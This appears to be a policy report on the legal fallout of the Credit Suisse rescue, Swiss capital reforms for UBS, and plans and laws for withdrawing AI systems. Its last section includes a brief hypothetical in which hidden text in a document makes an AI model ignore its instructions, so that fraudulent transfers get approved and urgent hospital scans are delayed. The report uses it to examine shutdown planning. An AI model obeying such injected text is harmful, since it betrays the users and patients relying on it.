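If the Supreme Court confirms that the write-off was unlawful, the bondholders will still need someone to pay them. Clancy and Wilkes (2025) wrote in *UBS and the legal labyrinth of Credit Suisse's AT1 debt* that UBS could owe billions, or possibly nothing. CDBF sets out the main possibilities.

| Who would pay | On what ground | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
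| UBS | The bonds come back into force | It is unclear whether a court, FINMA or UBS can revive bonds that no longer exist |
| UBS | Damages | Credit Suisse acted without fault, because it obeyed an enforceable order |
| UBS | Unjust enrichment, meaning a gain without a legal basis | UBS will say that the terms of the merger already reflected this gain |
| FINMA or the Swiss state | State liability for an unlawful order | Bondholders must use a separate procedure and prove their loss |

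UBS's defence against a claim of unjust enrichment conflicts with the email Credit Suisse sent on the afternoon of 19 March, which said the offer did not take the write-off into account. UBS raised its offer later that day, so the final price may have reflected the write-off even if the earlier offer did not. A court would have to reconstruct a negotiation that left few records.

A claim against the state would raise the question of how much the bondholders had lost, which depends on what their bonds would have been worth without the write-off.

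| Value without the write-off | Share of face value | All AT1 bonds (CHF billion) | The three companies (USD million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full repayment | 100% | 16.5 | 6.4 |
| Market price before the weekend | About 30% | 5.0 | 1.9 |
| The purchase price, paid to bondholders first | 18% | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| No merger and a failed bank | 0% | 0 | 0 |

The market price is not a neutral measure either, because it already reflected hope that a buyer would save the bank. CDBF thinks a court could conclude that the bonds would have been worthless by the end of the weekend if the merger had failed. The bondholders could then win on legality and still receive nothing from the state. They would do much better if UBS had to restore the bonds in full. CDBF expects the practical consequences to remain unsettled for several years even if the Supreme Court upholds the decision.

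### The shareholders' claims

Credit Suisse's former shareholders have also sued the state, and the Supreme Court has dismissed at least two of their claims. A couple from the canton of Aargau brought the earlier case. Swissinfo's *Court rejects Credit Suisse shareholder compensation claim* reports that they had bought 38,000 shares shortly before the takeover, relying on reassurances from the Federal Council. CDBF's *State responsibility (Act I)* dates the purchases to between 10 and 15 March 2023. The couple also argued that Credit Suisse had been worth around CHF 10 billion, so the government had made UBS a gift of some CHF 7 billion at the shareholders' expense.

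The court rejected their claim on 23 May 2025, and its presiding judge stressed that the decision applied only to this case. The court's written reasons drew heavily on the parliamentary inquiry. A year earlier, the judge preparing the case had refused to wait for the inquiry's report because its conclusions would not bind the court (CDBF).

The claim decided on 7 October 2025 went further and challenged the use of emergency law itself. According to the Supreme Court's press release, *Klage gegen Eidgenossenschaft abgewiesen* (2025), the plaintiff had spent CHF 149,900 on Credit Suisse shares between 2014 and 2022. He received 533 UBS shares for his 12,000 Credit Suisse shares and demanded CHF 140,783 from the state. He argued that the emergency ordinance was unlawful and had caused his loss, and that the government should have acted in autumn 2022. He also argued that the takeover had in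 effect expropriated shareholders without full compensation.

His claim implies a value of CHF 9,117 for the UBS shares, or about CHF 17 each, so he was asking taxpayers to cover almost all of the fall in his investment since 2014. But according to Lindemann Law's *Recent case law on the CS/UBS emergency merger*, Credit Suisse's share price had been falling since 2012 and had collapsed in 2021. Much of his loss therefore had nothing to do with the government's decisions in March 2023.

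The court announced its decision orally, and lawyers and banks waited eleven months for the written reasons, which appeared in September 2026. According to Bilanz's *Bundesgericht stützt Bundesrat bei CS-Notrecht* (2026), the court accepted that the conditions for emergency law had been met during the rescue. Bilanz concluded that the government's emergency powers are extensive but qualified, and that the court had left some possibilities open. Feller and Frey (2026), in *Swiss Supreme Court dismisses another state liability claim after Credit Suisse–UBS merger*, also read the judgment as upholding the use of emergency powers.

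The Supreme Court's view helps FINMA with only part of the AT1 case. It is hard to reconcile with the lower court's argument that a commercial deal between two banks did not justify emergency law. But it does not resolve the objections that article 5a was too vague, delegated too much to FINMA or took property without compensation. The shareholder's claim concerned the takeover, in which he had at least received UBS shares.

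Under the Merger Act, shareholders can also sue UBS and ask a court to review whether the terms of their share exchange were fair. UBS won a Supreme Court appeal in such a dispute in February 2025, according to its lawyers, Bär & Karrer (2025). The ruling concerned which court should hear these claims and did not decide whether CHF 3 billion was a fair price.

### The cancelled bonuses

The government won most clearly on bonuses. The emergency ordinance of 16 March 2023 required the finance ministry to take measures on pay under article 10a of the Banking Act. In May the ministry cancelled or reduced the outstanding bonuses of Credit Suisse's top three levels of management. Twelve of those affected appealed.

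The Federal Administrative Court ruled in their favour, announcing the judgment on 13 May 2025 (*Press release regarding judgment B-3655/2023*). It found that the bonuses were binding claims under employment contracts and therefore protected property. In its view, the Banking Act allowed measures on pay only while a bank was receiving state aid, and Credit Suisse's aid had ended by 11 August 2023 at the latest (Swissinfo). The court added that neither the ministry nor UBS had shown that any of the twelve managers had caused excessive risks. About 1,000 people could have benefited from the ruling, according to Swissinfo.

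On that reading, the ministry could have withheld the bonuses for only about eleven weeks after its order, and UBS would then have had to pay them. The Supreme Court rejected that reading in October 2026, upholding appeals by the government and UBS and finding the cuts lawful, as finews reported in *Bonuses for Former CS Executives Were Rightly Cut* (2026). The measures were meant to keep public money from paying for bonuses (Blick's *Le TF confirme la suppression des bonus chez Credit Suisse* (2026)), and a short delay would hardly have achieved that. According to Bilanz, the court criticised the lower court for interpreting the law too narrowly and ignoring the legislature's intent.

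Critics make a similar complaint about the AT1 decision, so FINMA has reason to be encouraged. If the Supreme Court again gives more weight to purpose than to wording, it may accept that bonds designed to absorb losses should do so when a bank needs a state rescue. But in the bonus case the judges were interpreting an article that parliament had passed on pay at banks that receive state aid. For the AT1 bonds, FINMA can rely only on its general powers, a contract whose wording favours the investors, and an article that the government wrote on the day of the rescue.

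### The bondholders' suit in New York

In June 2024 a group of international bondholders with claims of about USD 370 million tried to avoid the Swiss courts by suing Switzerland in New York. American law normally makes foreign states immune from such suits, except over their commercial activities. The bondholders therefore needed to show that Switzerland had acted like a private participant in the market.

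A US district court dismissed the case against Switzerland on 30 September 2025, the day before the bondholders won in a Swiss court. Corriere del Ticino's *AT1 Credit Suisse, respinto negli USA il ricorso contro la Confederazione* (2026) reports that an appeals court upheld the dismissal in July 2026 because Switzerland had acted as a regulator.

The American courts did not need to decide whether the write-off was lawful. Their decision does not contradict the Swiss judges who relied on Keller-Sutter's statement about a commercial solution. The merger was a contract between two companies, whereas only a public authority could order a bank to cancel its bonds.

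### What an official can still improvise

| Measure in March 2023 | Question before the court | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency law that enabled the takeover | Does the state owe a former shareholder damages? | No, and the conditions for emergency law were met |
| Cancelling managers' bonuses | Does the Banking Act allow permanent cuts? | Yes |
| Writing off the AT1 bonds | Did a contract, a statute or valid emergency law allow it? | The lower court said no, and the appeal is pending |
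| Writing off the AT1 bonds | Can American courts hear a claim against Switzerland? | No |

In another such crisis, an official could be fairly confident that a takeover arranged by emergency ordinance would hold up in court. Cutting bonuses is legally safer, because the Banking Act authorizes it. Changing creditors' rights at short notice is the measure most likely to fail in court. In these rulings, the courts did not decide how far the government could go if resolution would clearly have worked as well.

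The write-off would have had a much stronger legal basis in a resolution, because the Banking Act sets out when FINMA may impose losses on creditors. This advantage of the plan mattered little in March 2023, when officials had to worry about markets opening on Monday and the first judgment on the AT1 bonds was more than two and a half years away.

The improvised rescue could still be expensive. The state earned CHF 193 million from its two guarantees, but it would owe roughly 26 times that amount if it had to compensate every AT1 bondholder at the market price before the weekend. Yet none of the lawsuits has threatened the takeover itself, and the ministers who arranged it would not personally have to pay the compensation. If FINMA wins its appeal, the next government will have even less legal reason to prefer the prepared plan.

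## 2023 to December 2026: Switzerland and others repair the regime

UBS could take over Credit Suisse in March 2023, but no Swiss bank is large enough to take over UBS. UBS's assets equal 167% of Switzerland's annual economic output, according to the Federal Council's *Botschaft zur Änderung des Bankengesetzes* (2026), the dispatch that presented the government's main reform to parliament. No other country has a G-SIB this large relative to its economy.

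If no buyer came forward, the state could still nationalise the bank, but Swiss law does not provide for this. The Federal Council's *Government handling of the CS crisis* (2024), its reply to the parliamentary inquiry, describes the risks of temporary public ownership as hard to gauge and barely justifiable.

The Federal Council proposed a broad package of repairs in April 2024 and settled the main points in June 2025. Some parts have advanced much faster than others.

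| Weakness in 2023 | Repair | How far it has got |
|---|---|---|
| Losses on foreign subsidiaries drained the parent bank's capital | More CET1 capital behind those subsidiaries | One chamber of parliament has approved a 90% rule |
| Some assets were worth less in a crisis than in the books | Stricter treatment of software and of assets without a market price | In force from 1 January 2027 |
| No law provided for state-guaranteed central bank loans | A permanent public liquidity backstop | Proposed to parliament |
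| The authorities had few tools and coordinated poorly | Measures on resolvability and cooperation | Consultation planned for summer 2026 |
| AT1 bonds absorbed losses only at the very end | Stricter terms for the bonds | Considered and rejected by the government |

### Selling a subsidiary bought with borrowed money

Suppose a Swiss parent bank values a foreign subsidiary at USD 10 billion on its books. Under the present rules, the parent needs CET1 capital, which is shareholders' money, for only about 45% of that value, or USD 4.5 billion. It can finance the other USD 5.5 billion with AT1 bonds and ordinary debt.

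In a crisis, the best offer for the subsidiary is 4 billion. If the parent accepts, it loses 6 billion and is left 1.5 billion short of the 5.5 billion it borrowed. That 1.5 billion has to come out of the capital that protects the parent's own lending and trading. The table shows how this capital would change under different rules.

| CET1 required behind the subsidiary | Parent sells for 4 billion | Parent keeps it and writes it down to 4 billion |
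|---|---|---|
| 45% (present rule) | −1.5 | −3.3 |
| 50% | −1.0 | −3.0 |
| 90% | +3.0 | −0.6 |
| 100% | +4.0 | 0 |

Writing the subsidiary down to 4 billion weakens the parent more than selling it for 4 billion, because the parent still needs capital for the value that remains. But a parent that has not yet written the subsidiary down can avoid showing any loss by keeping it. Under the present rule, any sale below 5.5 billion leaves the parent weaker, so its managers have a reason to keep a business they ought to sell.

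Credit Suisse faced this problem in 2022. Within a year its parent bank wrote down its foreign subsidiaries by 60% of their original book value, the same proportion as in the example, and the parent's CET1 ratio fell from 13.4% to 9.7%. The bank estimated that selling the businesses outright would force it to write off even more. It feared how markets would react to such a low ratio, so it sold only parts of the businesses.

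The Federal Council also says that the parent temporarily fell below its CET1 requirement before the bank raised new capital in the last quarter of 2022. The breach was too brief to give FINMA grounds for a resolution.

It is less certain that the sales would have saved Credit Suisse. The government says only that they could have helped to stabilise it. They would at least have shown clients that the bank was carrying out its strategy, which many doubted.

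### From 100% to 90%

The government proposes to make shareholders finance the foreign subsidiaries completely. The Bundesrat's draft law, *Bundesgesetz über die Banken und Sparkassen* (2026), would require all systemically important banks to deduct these holdings from the parent's CET1 capital. The requirement would start at 65% and rise by five percentage points a year to 100%. Only UBS currently has foreign subsidiaries large enough for it to matter.

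A committee of the Council of States, the upper chamber, weakened the plan. economiesuisse's *Bankenregulierung* (2026) reports that the committee kept the 100% requirement but would have let UBS meet half of it with AT1 bonds. According to Private Banker International, the committee also wanted a new rule requiring UBS to stop paying dividends and buying back shares if its CET1 ratio fell below about 11%, and to cut variable pay if the ratio did not recover in time. Kaesebier reports in *Swiss finance minister criticises parliamentary step to soften UBS rules* that the finance minister, Karin Keller-Sutter, criticised the committee's decision on 1 September.

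The government had rejected a similar idea in April. The 7% trigger on AT1 bonds is about half of UBS's current CET1 ratio, and the government expects customers and investors to abandon a G-SIB long before its ratio falls that far. The committee's version would therefore have raised the useful backing only from 45% to 50%, which makes little difference in the table. The new trigger would have kept money in the bank without turning any bonds into capital.

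On 23 September 2026 the Council of States voted 29 to 16 for a different compromise, which would require UBS to hold CET1 capital for 90% of the value of its foreign subsidiaries (trend.at, *UBS-Niederlage in Kapitalstreit in Schweizer Parlament*, 2026). The chamber also rejected the government's proposed 100%.

The government had considered 90% too, but objected that losses abroad would still reduce the parent's capital. It also disliked the incentive to revalue subsidiaries upwards. If a parent raises a subsidiary's book value by 1 billion, its CET1 capital rises by 1 billion, but it has to set aside only part of the gain and can pay out the rest. Both objections are sound in principle, but a 90% requirement would keep most of the benefit of the government's plan. The parent could pay out only a tenth of such a gain, compared with more than half today, and in the example a write-down of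 6 billion would cost it 0.6 billion.

The economic committee of the National Council, the lower chamber, voted 13 to 12 on 24 November for 90% backing. Colliander (2026), in *Bakslag för UBS*, reports that the committee rejected full backing by 17 to 7 and that a large minority wanted 80%. The committee also asked the government to study another way of valuing the subsidiaries that could reduce the capital UBS needs. The government had considered such methods in April and found that they would not solve the problem, because a buyer in a crisis pays the market price for subsidiaries regardless of their book value.

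The full National Council is due to vote in December, and no result had appeared by 5 December. If it changes the upper chamber's version, the bill will return to that chamber and the decision will slip into 2027. The law is also subject to an optional referendum, which the Social Democrats have hinted they could call for if parliament softens the rules.

### The cost to UBS

UBS estimates that the 90% rule would raise its parent bank's CET1 capital requirement by about USD 16 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Swiss Lawmakers Advance 90% Capital Proposal for Foreign Subsidiaries* (2026). The amount UBS still has to find may differ.

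Readers can reproduce the figure fairly closely from the government's numbers. UBS's foreign subsidiaries will be worth about USD 37 billion in the parent's books after UBS withdraws some capital from them, as it plans to do. At UBS's target CET1 ratio, the present rules already imply 50% backing. Raising this to 90% takes another 40% of 37 billion, or about 15 billion, and raising it to 100% takes about 19 billion.

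But UBS already holds part of this capital. The government calculated that at the end of 2025 the parent was about USD 9 billion short of the requirement under the full 100% rule and the new ordinance, even after paying all planned dividends and share buybacks. The 90% rule would reduce the deduction by USD 3.7 billion, so the gap would be nearer USD 5 billion if the rule required nothing for the remaining tenth. The parent had also set aside USD 9 billion to pay out to the group's holding company. If it kept that money, it would already meet the 100% rule and the ordinance.

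These estimates are for a single date, and exchange rates or growth abroad could change them. Still, analysts expect UBS to earn more than USD 13 billion a year from 2028, so it could probably build up the capital over several years without selling new shares.

UBS objects mainly on competitive grounds. Before the September vote, it said that 90% was no compromise and would do lasting damage to its competitiveness. The Schweizerische Bankiervereinigung, the Swiss bankers' association, complains that excluding AT1 bonds contradicts the Basel standards and foreign practice. After the November vote, it warned of consequences far beyond UBS and the financial centre, according to *Swiss Bankers Association makes urgent appeal to National Council* (2026). economiesuisse, the Swiss business federation, had welcomed the softer version but still called full backing a uniquely Swiss approach.

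The government replies that the group's CET1 ratio would remain within the range of its international competitors. It puts the ratio at 15.5% under its plan, compared with UBS's current target of 14%. BSS, a consultancy the government hired to assess the reforms, found that UBS would still have much less capital than many of the experts BSS interviewed thought necessary.

Some shareholders want UBS to leave Switzerland. In September 2026 the bank discussed moving its headquarters, for example by merging with a foreign bank. In October the American fund manager Artisan Partners urged it to leave because of the rules, and estimated their cost to shareholders at USD 36 billion in market value. But by mid-November Reuters reported that UBS was about to stop fighting the rules. If UBS did move, another country's authority would have to lead its resolution, and Switzerland would have less control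 over the plan while still having the customers.

In a document for the public, UBS (2026) also disputes what went wrong in 2023. It argues that regulatory concessions hid Credit Suisse's capital weakness and delayed the response, and that applying the existing rules consistently would have led to earlier intervention. The parliamentary inquiry offers good evidence for this, since it criticised the filter that FINMA had granted the parent bank. But stricter supervision and more capital solve different parts of the problem. Removing the filter would only have exposed the losses sooner. The government points out that selling the subsidiaries would still have cut the parent's capital ratio, because its shareholders had financed less than half of the subsidiaries' value.

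### Cash, powers and AT1 bonds

There has been less progress on liquidity. In December 2024 the government attributed the lack of a permanent public liquidity backstop to "a political process", and the bill was still before parliament in April 2026. Until it passes, a resolution of UBS would depend on emergency law for cash, as Credit Suisse's would have. The Supreme Court's acceptance of emergency powers in 2023 reduces the legal risk, but it does not help FINMA assure depositors in advance that the money will be there.

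The new capital rules help a little here, because a better-capitalised parent is more likely to pass the solvency test for emergency loans.

The government left earlier intervention and the tools for a resolution to a later bill. Among other things, it wants to improve enforcement of the rules, make banks easier to resolve and help the authorities work together. One measure would move FINMA's requirements for banks' boards and managers from a supervisory circular into law or ordinance, which could give FINMA a stronger legal basis than it had with Credit Suisse.

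In March 2023 the authorities had no prepared way to sell a bank during a resolution. That would also have to come from this later work, and it is unlikely to arrive soon. The capital bill took ten months to get from an outline to a dispatch, and more than seven months after that, parliament had not finished with it. The consultation on the remaining measures was not due to open until summer 2026.

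The government considered AT1 bond terms that would automatically stop interest and repayments while a bank's CET1 ratio was still fairly high. It decided against them because Swiss banks sell these bonds in a market dominated by EU and British rules, and investors might not buy a unique Swiss version. The change would have kept some cash in a struggling bank, but it would not have settled when state support triggers a write-off, which was the question in FINMA's court case.

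Authorities abroad have gone further. The Bundesrat reports that the European Central Bank and the Financial Stability Institute of the Bank for International Settlements have called for AT1 bonds to count only towards the funds available in a resolution. Australia decided in December 2025 to stop counting them as core capital, and will make banks hold more CET1 capital and subordinated debt instead. Both approaches fit what happened at Credit Suisse, where the bonds absorbed no losses until the authorities had given up on keeping the bank independent. They also weaken the Swiss bankers' appeal to international practice, which may be about to change.

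### Could UBS be resolved?

UBS has the basic structure that a single point of entry needs, because its top company does almost nothing except own the rest of the group and issue the securities that would absorb losses.

The distribution of capital within the group is less reassuring, because the foreign subsidiaries have clearly higher capital ratios than the Swiss companies. At the end of 2025 the parent bank reported CET1 capital of 8% of its unweighted assets, but this falls to 3.6% once the foreign subsidiaries are deducted. In a crisis, foreign supervisors could keep the subsidiaries' capital within their borders, which would leave the Swiss parent with less capital to absorb losses.

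The loss of foreign supervisors' trust after March 2023 makes this more likely. FINMA and the SNB both support the government's 100% rule, which would give UBS a strong reason to move capital home. Each 10 billion that the parent withdraws from a foreign subsidiary now frees 4.5 billion of its CET1 capital, and would free all 10 billion under the rule. UBS has already begun to move capital home, and plans to withdraw another USD 5 billion from its British and American subsidiaries by 2028.

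The government also considered simplifying UBS by law. It could have separated the American business, but that could have required a constitutional amendment. It could also have turned the parent bank into a pure holding company like the one above it, but that might have more than doubled the capital needed. The government judged both changes disproportionate. However, a smaller UBS would be easier to sell or close, and none of the measures now before parliament would force it to shrink. In its defence, the government notes that UBS is much smaller relative to the economy than it was in the 2008 crisis, even after taking over Credit Suisse.

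### Rarer failures or a usable plan

The government's stated aim for the capital rule is to reduce the chance that a resolution or a state rescue becomes necessary, rather than to make resolution more likely. This may protect taxpayers better, because a bank that can sell a failing business in time does not reach the point where ministers have to choose between resolution and rescue.

The rule could also help on that Sunday, because a parent with more capital can survive larger losses during a restructuring, and a simpler group with more of its money in Switzerland is easier to resolve. The government expects these changes to make a resolution more likely to succeed.

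But capital helps least against a loss of confidence like the one at Credit Suisse. Requiring the parent to deduct its foreign subsidiaries from its capital in full could even make it harder for FINMA to decide to step in. After the deduction, losses on those subsidiaries no longer lower the parent's capital ratio. The rule should work this way, because shareholders have already paid for those losses. It also means a crisis abroad would be less likely to cause a breach of the capital rules that FINMA could act on, so FINMA would have to rely even more on its judgement about liquidity and confidence.

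The rule also does not change what officials think of the alternatives. In December 2024 the government still considered the takeover its best option. Ministers who hold that view would be reluctant to put UBS into resolution, even with no Swiss buyer available. Guaranteed cash and a tested way to sell parts of the bank during a resolution are the measures most likely to change their minds, but parliament is dealing with capital first.

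## 2023 to 2026: AI systems get shutdown plans on paper

A shutdown plan is a procedure for withdrawing, suspending or switching off an AI system that people already use. Like a bank's resolution plan, it has to specify who gives the order and on what grounds. It should also cover what users will do once the system is unavailable, but most plans and laws since 2023 leave that out.

### What the companies promised

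AI companies began to publish safety policies in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul the following May, sixteen of them signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. By the time METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compared the results, twelve companies had published a policy. (METR is a research group that evaluates AI models.)

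The signatories agreed to set thresholds for severe risks and to write down what they would do if a model reached one. According to *New voluntary commitments AI Seoul Summit*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, they would "in the extreme" not develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the thresholds. They would keep a model deployed only if they judged the remaining risk acceptable, which amounts to a promise to withdraw a model that became too dangerous. But the companies set the thresholds and judge whether a model has reached them. The commitments are voluntary and include no plan for customers who rely on a model.

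The decision would also stay inside the company. *All the lab's AI safety plans*, a comparison of the 2025 policies, describes who would make it. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, escalated high-risk cases to its board and to a trust that helps oversee the company. At Google DeepMind, internal safety councils approved the response. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, had an advisory group that reported to its leadership and a board committee.

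In banking terms, these are recovery plans. Credit Suisse's managers avoided an emergency loan partly because they feared alarming depositors, and an AI company has similar reasons to put off withdrawing its main product.

A company can also take steps short of shutting a model down. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes measures ranging from blocking particular users or limiting how often they can use the model to removing a capability or withdrawing the model. It advises developers to keep control of access, maintain a team for emergencies, and warn business customers in advance that these steps might be necessary. The framework does not work for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot recall the copies.

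### Stop and recall powers in Europe

The EU's AI Act contains two kinds of shutdown power. The first belongs to the person operating a high-risk system, such as software that helps to diagnose patients. Under Article 14, that person must be able to interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar, and the system must come to a halt in a safe state. A hospital that notices something wrong with its own system can therefore stop it, but still has to find another way of doing the work.

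Most of these duties do not apply yet. A package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus delayed their start for many high-risk systems from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into medical devices and other regulated products, they now start on 2 August 2028 (National Law Review).

Public authorities hold the other power. Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 79*, a national authority that finds a risky system in breach of the Act can require the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it. The operator has at most 15 working days to do so, which is much longer than a resolution weekend. If it misses the deadline, the authority can take the system off its national market itself.

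The European Commission holds this power over general-purpose models, which other companies build products on. *Article 93* of the AI Act (AI Act Service Desk) allows it to "request" that a developer restrict, withdraw or recall a model where this is necessary and appropriate. If the developer refuses, the Commission can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or EUR 15 million, whichever is higher. The Omnibus did not delay the rules for these models.

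The Commission may first open a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer binding and close the case. This is a sensible way to avoid an unnecessary recall. It also means officials will often have a negotiated alternative when they consider withdrawing a model, as the Swiss did when they considered resolution.

A single case could involve several authorities. The Omnibus gives the Commission's AI Office a role in supervising systems whose provider also made the underlying model, but SCL's *Council of the EU approves AI Omnibus reforms* reports that national authorities remain responsible for some areas, including financial institutions. If a bank and a hospital both use products built on the same faulty model, the Commission can act on the model while different national authorities deal with the two products. G-SIBs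 have a single point of entry and a crisis management group to coordinate such decisions, but the AI Act has no equivalent that covers countries outside the EU.

### From an off switch to incident reports

California nearly passed a law requiring AI developers to be able to shut down their largest models. SB 1047, which the state legislature passed in August 2024, covered models that cost more than USD 100 million to train. Before training one, a developer would have had to build in a way to promptly carry out a "full shutdown" and describe the conditions for using it. The requirement would have applied to modified versions only if the developer still controlled them. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would also have needed a way to shut down their customers' models.

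The bill would also have required developers to consider whether a shutdown could disrupt critical infrastructure, but not to arrange a substitute. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024, objecting that it regulated models by their size and cost regardless of whether people used them in high-risk settings. His objection has some merit for shutdown plans in particular, because the harm from switching off a model depends on who is using it rather than on what it cost to train.

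Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder law, SB 53. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks and how they respond to critical safety incidents. They must report such incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. SB 53 does not require a full shutdown capability.

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. It creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, the regulator that joined Credit Suisse's crisis management group in 2022. Illinois followed with SB 315 in 2026. Anthropic supported all three laws, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes as transparency laws in *Policy on the AI Exponential*.

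The federal government has no binding shutdown procedure, but it does intervene. In June 2026 it used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw two models already in use. In August ARI (2026), a policy organisation, wrote that the Trump administration was regularly preventing the release of new models on unspecified criteria. The White House shared its framework for vetting models only with selected companies and did not plan to publish it, according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). In September President Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

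Unpublished criteria for withdrawing an AI system make it hard for anyone to prepare. A hospital, for example, cannot plan for a withdrawal if it does not know what would lead to one. FINMA had leeway too, but the law named its grounds for intervening, and investors knew roughly what would follow.

Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* quotes a presidential memorandum from June 2026, NSPM-11, which directs national security agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system that American forces depend on. The military has a good reason to want this, since people could die if a system were disabled during an operation. But a developer may then need the government's consent to shut down a dangerous model for everyone.

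### Proposals for a government power

The most detailed proposal came from a company that the power would apply to. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) published a framework for American legislation, covering developers with more than USD 500 million in annual AI revenue or more than USD 1 billion in annual AI research spending. It would apply to those that build models using more than 10^25 computing operations. A government agency could act if:

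- the developer had not completed or published the required safety documents,
- the independent evaluator was unqualified or not sufficiently disinterested,
- the evaluator had too little time or access, or
- the developer's risk assessment or the evaluator found a significant risk of catastrophe, even with safeguards in place.

The agency could then seek fines or a ban on further releases. In extreme cases it could have the developer restrict access to models already in use.

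Anthropic also suggested ways to prevent abuse. One would require the agency to go to court before imposing anything, except for temporary measures against imminent dangers, which would lapse if the court did not uphold them. Another would bar the agency from acting on its own assessment of the risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but unlike FINMA, the agency could not act if the published assessments were reassuring and its own staff disagreed.

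OpenAI had published a different plan eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) points out that OpenAI's evaluator could not block a deployment, whereas Anthropic's scheme would let the government block or reverse one. The institute also found that most of what OpenAI's scheme would need did not exist yet. By July the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all favoured bodies that could limit access to models considered too dangerous, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

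On 30 November 2026, Amodei outlined five principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026): risk assessments, mandatory testing, evaluators working inside the companies, limits on using AI to improve AI, and control over the industry's pace. In a passage quoted in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026), Amodei says he wants the government to be able to block commercial releases, as well as the training and use of models inside a company, through a well-defined administrative process.

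That would go further than the June framework by covering models the public has never used. These are also the easiest to stop, since no hospital depends on them yet. Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that Anthropic has already delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Such a delay may reduce a company's lead, but it does not interrupt anyone's work.

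| Instrument | Who could stop a model already in use | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments | The company | Voluntary |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | The Commission, by a request backed by fines | In force |
| EU AI Act, individual AI systems | National authorities, and the operator with a stop button | Most high-risk duties postponed to 2027 or 2028 |
| SB 1047 | The developer, using a mandatory shutdown capability | Vetoed |
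| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The developer, with no duty to have a shutdown capability | Enacted |
| Anthropic's June framework | An agency, possibly only through a court | Proposal |

Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to make AI a priority, but a political scientist quoted by Stanton expects the Trump administration to veto anything they pass.

### Exit plans for technology suppliers

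Financial regulators have spent more time on what happens to a supplier's customers. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has applied since January 2025 to banks, insurers, payment companies and other financial firms. A firm that relies on a technology supplier for an important function needs an exit plan in case the supplier fails or its service deteriorates. The firm must identify alternatives, work out how to move its data and operations, and test the plan. Its contract must also require the supplier to keep the service running during a transition period.

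DORA's definition of a technology service is broad enough to include an AI model that a bank uses over the internet. But if the bank buys access through a cloud company, its contract may be with that company rather than the model's developer. In November 2025 the European supervisors named 19 critical suppliers to oversee directly. The list included the cloud businesses of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, but not OpenAI or Anthropic.

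Under DORA, supervisors can, as a last resort, order financial firms to stop using a critical supplier's service, but they must give the firms enough time to carry out their exit plans for replacing it. The AI Act does not link its recall power to arrangements for replacing the recalled system.

The British regime for critical third parties puts more of the burden on the supplier, which must prepare for an orderly end to its services and help customers move to another. The rules took effect in January 2025 but apply only to companies that the Treasury designates. A year later, a parliamentary committee complained that the Treasury had not designated any and urged it to designate major AI and cloud providers.

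Both regimes are better suited to cases where a supplier goes bankrupt or a bank wants to change provider than to cases where a model is dangerous. A transition period is useful because the old service keeps running while the customer moves, but a safety shutdown may require that service to stop at once.

### A shutdown, step by step

Suppose a hospital group uses an AI model to decide which scans doctors should read first, and a payment company uses the same model to check transfers for fraud. A researcher then finds that hidden text in a document can make the model ignore its instructions. Criminals could use this flaw to get fraudulent transfers approved, and it could also push an urgent scan to the back of the queue.

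**Detection.** The developer has to establish whether the flaw is real and whether anyone has used it. Californian law could require the developer to report the flaw to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are at risk, but only if it qualifies as a critical safety incident. The hospital and the payment company might not see that report. The hospital might notice odd delays and the payment company unusual losses, but no existing plan provides for combining these observations.

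The developer could restrict certain uses or withdraw the model. In Europe, the Commission could request a withdrawal, probably after talking to the developer, and national authorities could act against the hospital's system. To decide well, they would need to compare the harm from the flaw with the harm from switching the model off. The developer knows most about the flaw, and its customers know what they would lose. None of the instruments requires anyone to collect both kinds of information in advance. Swiss officials were still trying to gather comparable information through their cost estimates in March 2023.

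**Notice.** The developer tells its customers. DORA may have given the payment company a contractual right to some warning, but the flaw could become more dangerous once the warning makes it public. No plan specifies how much notice a hospital should get in an emergency. In June 2026 the American government reportedly gave Anthropic itself only 90 minutes' notice (Daily Sabah, *Trump admin reportedly gave Anthropic 90 minutes to pull AI models*, 2026).

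**Substitute.** The payment company goes back to its old fraud software. Suppose it handles a million transfers a day, and the older software holds back 10,000 of them for a person to check, where the model held back 1,000. If an employee can check 50 a day, the company needs 200 employees for this work instead of 20. An exit plan to return to the previous system is then of little use unless the company has kept enough trained staff. The hospital has a similar staffing problem with its doctors. EU cybersecurity law requires hospitals to plan for business continuity, but not to write the detailed exit plans that DORA requires of financial firms.

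Both customers might instead switch to a rival model. Suppose the withdrawn model handled 40% of all such work, and its rivals handled the other 60% and could increase their workload by a tenth. The rivals could then take on another 6% of the total, which is only 15% of the displaced work. Each customer's exit plan could look sound to its supervisor, but most of the plans would fail on the same day. No authority is responsible for adding up the capacity that the plans rely on, or for deciding that the hospital should get it before an advertising agency.

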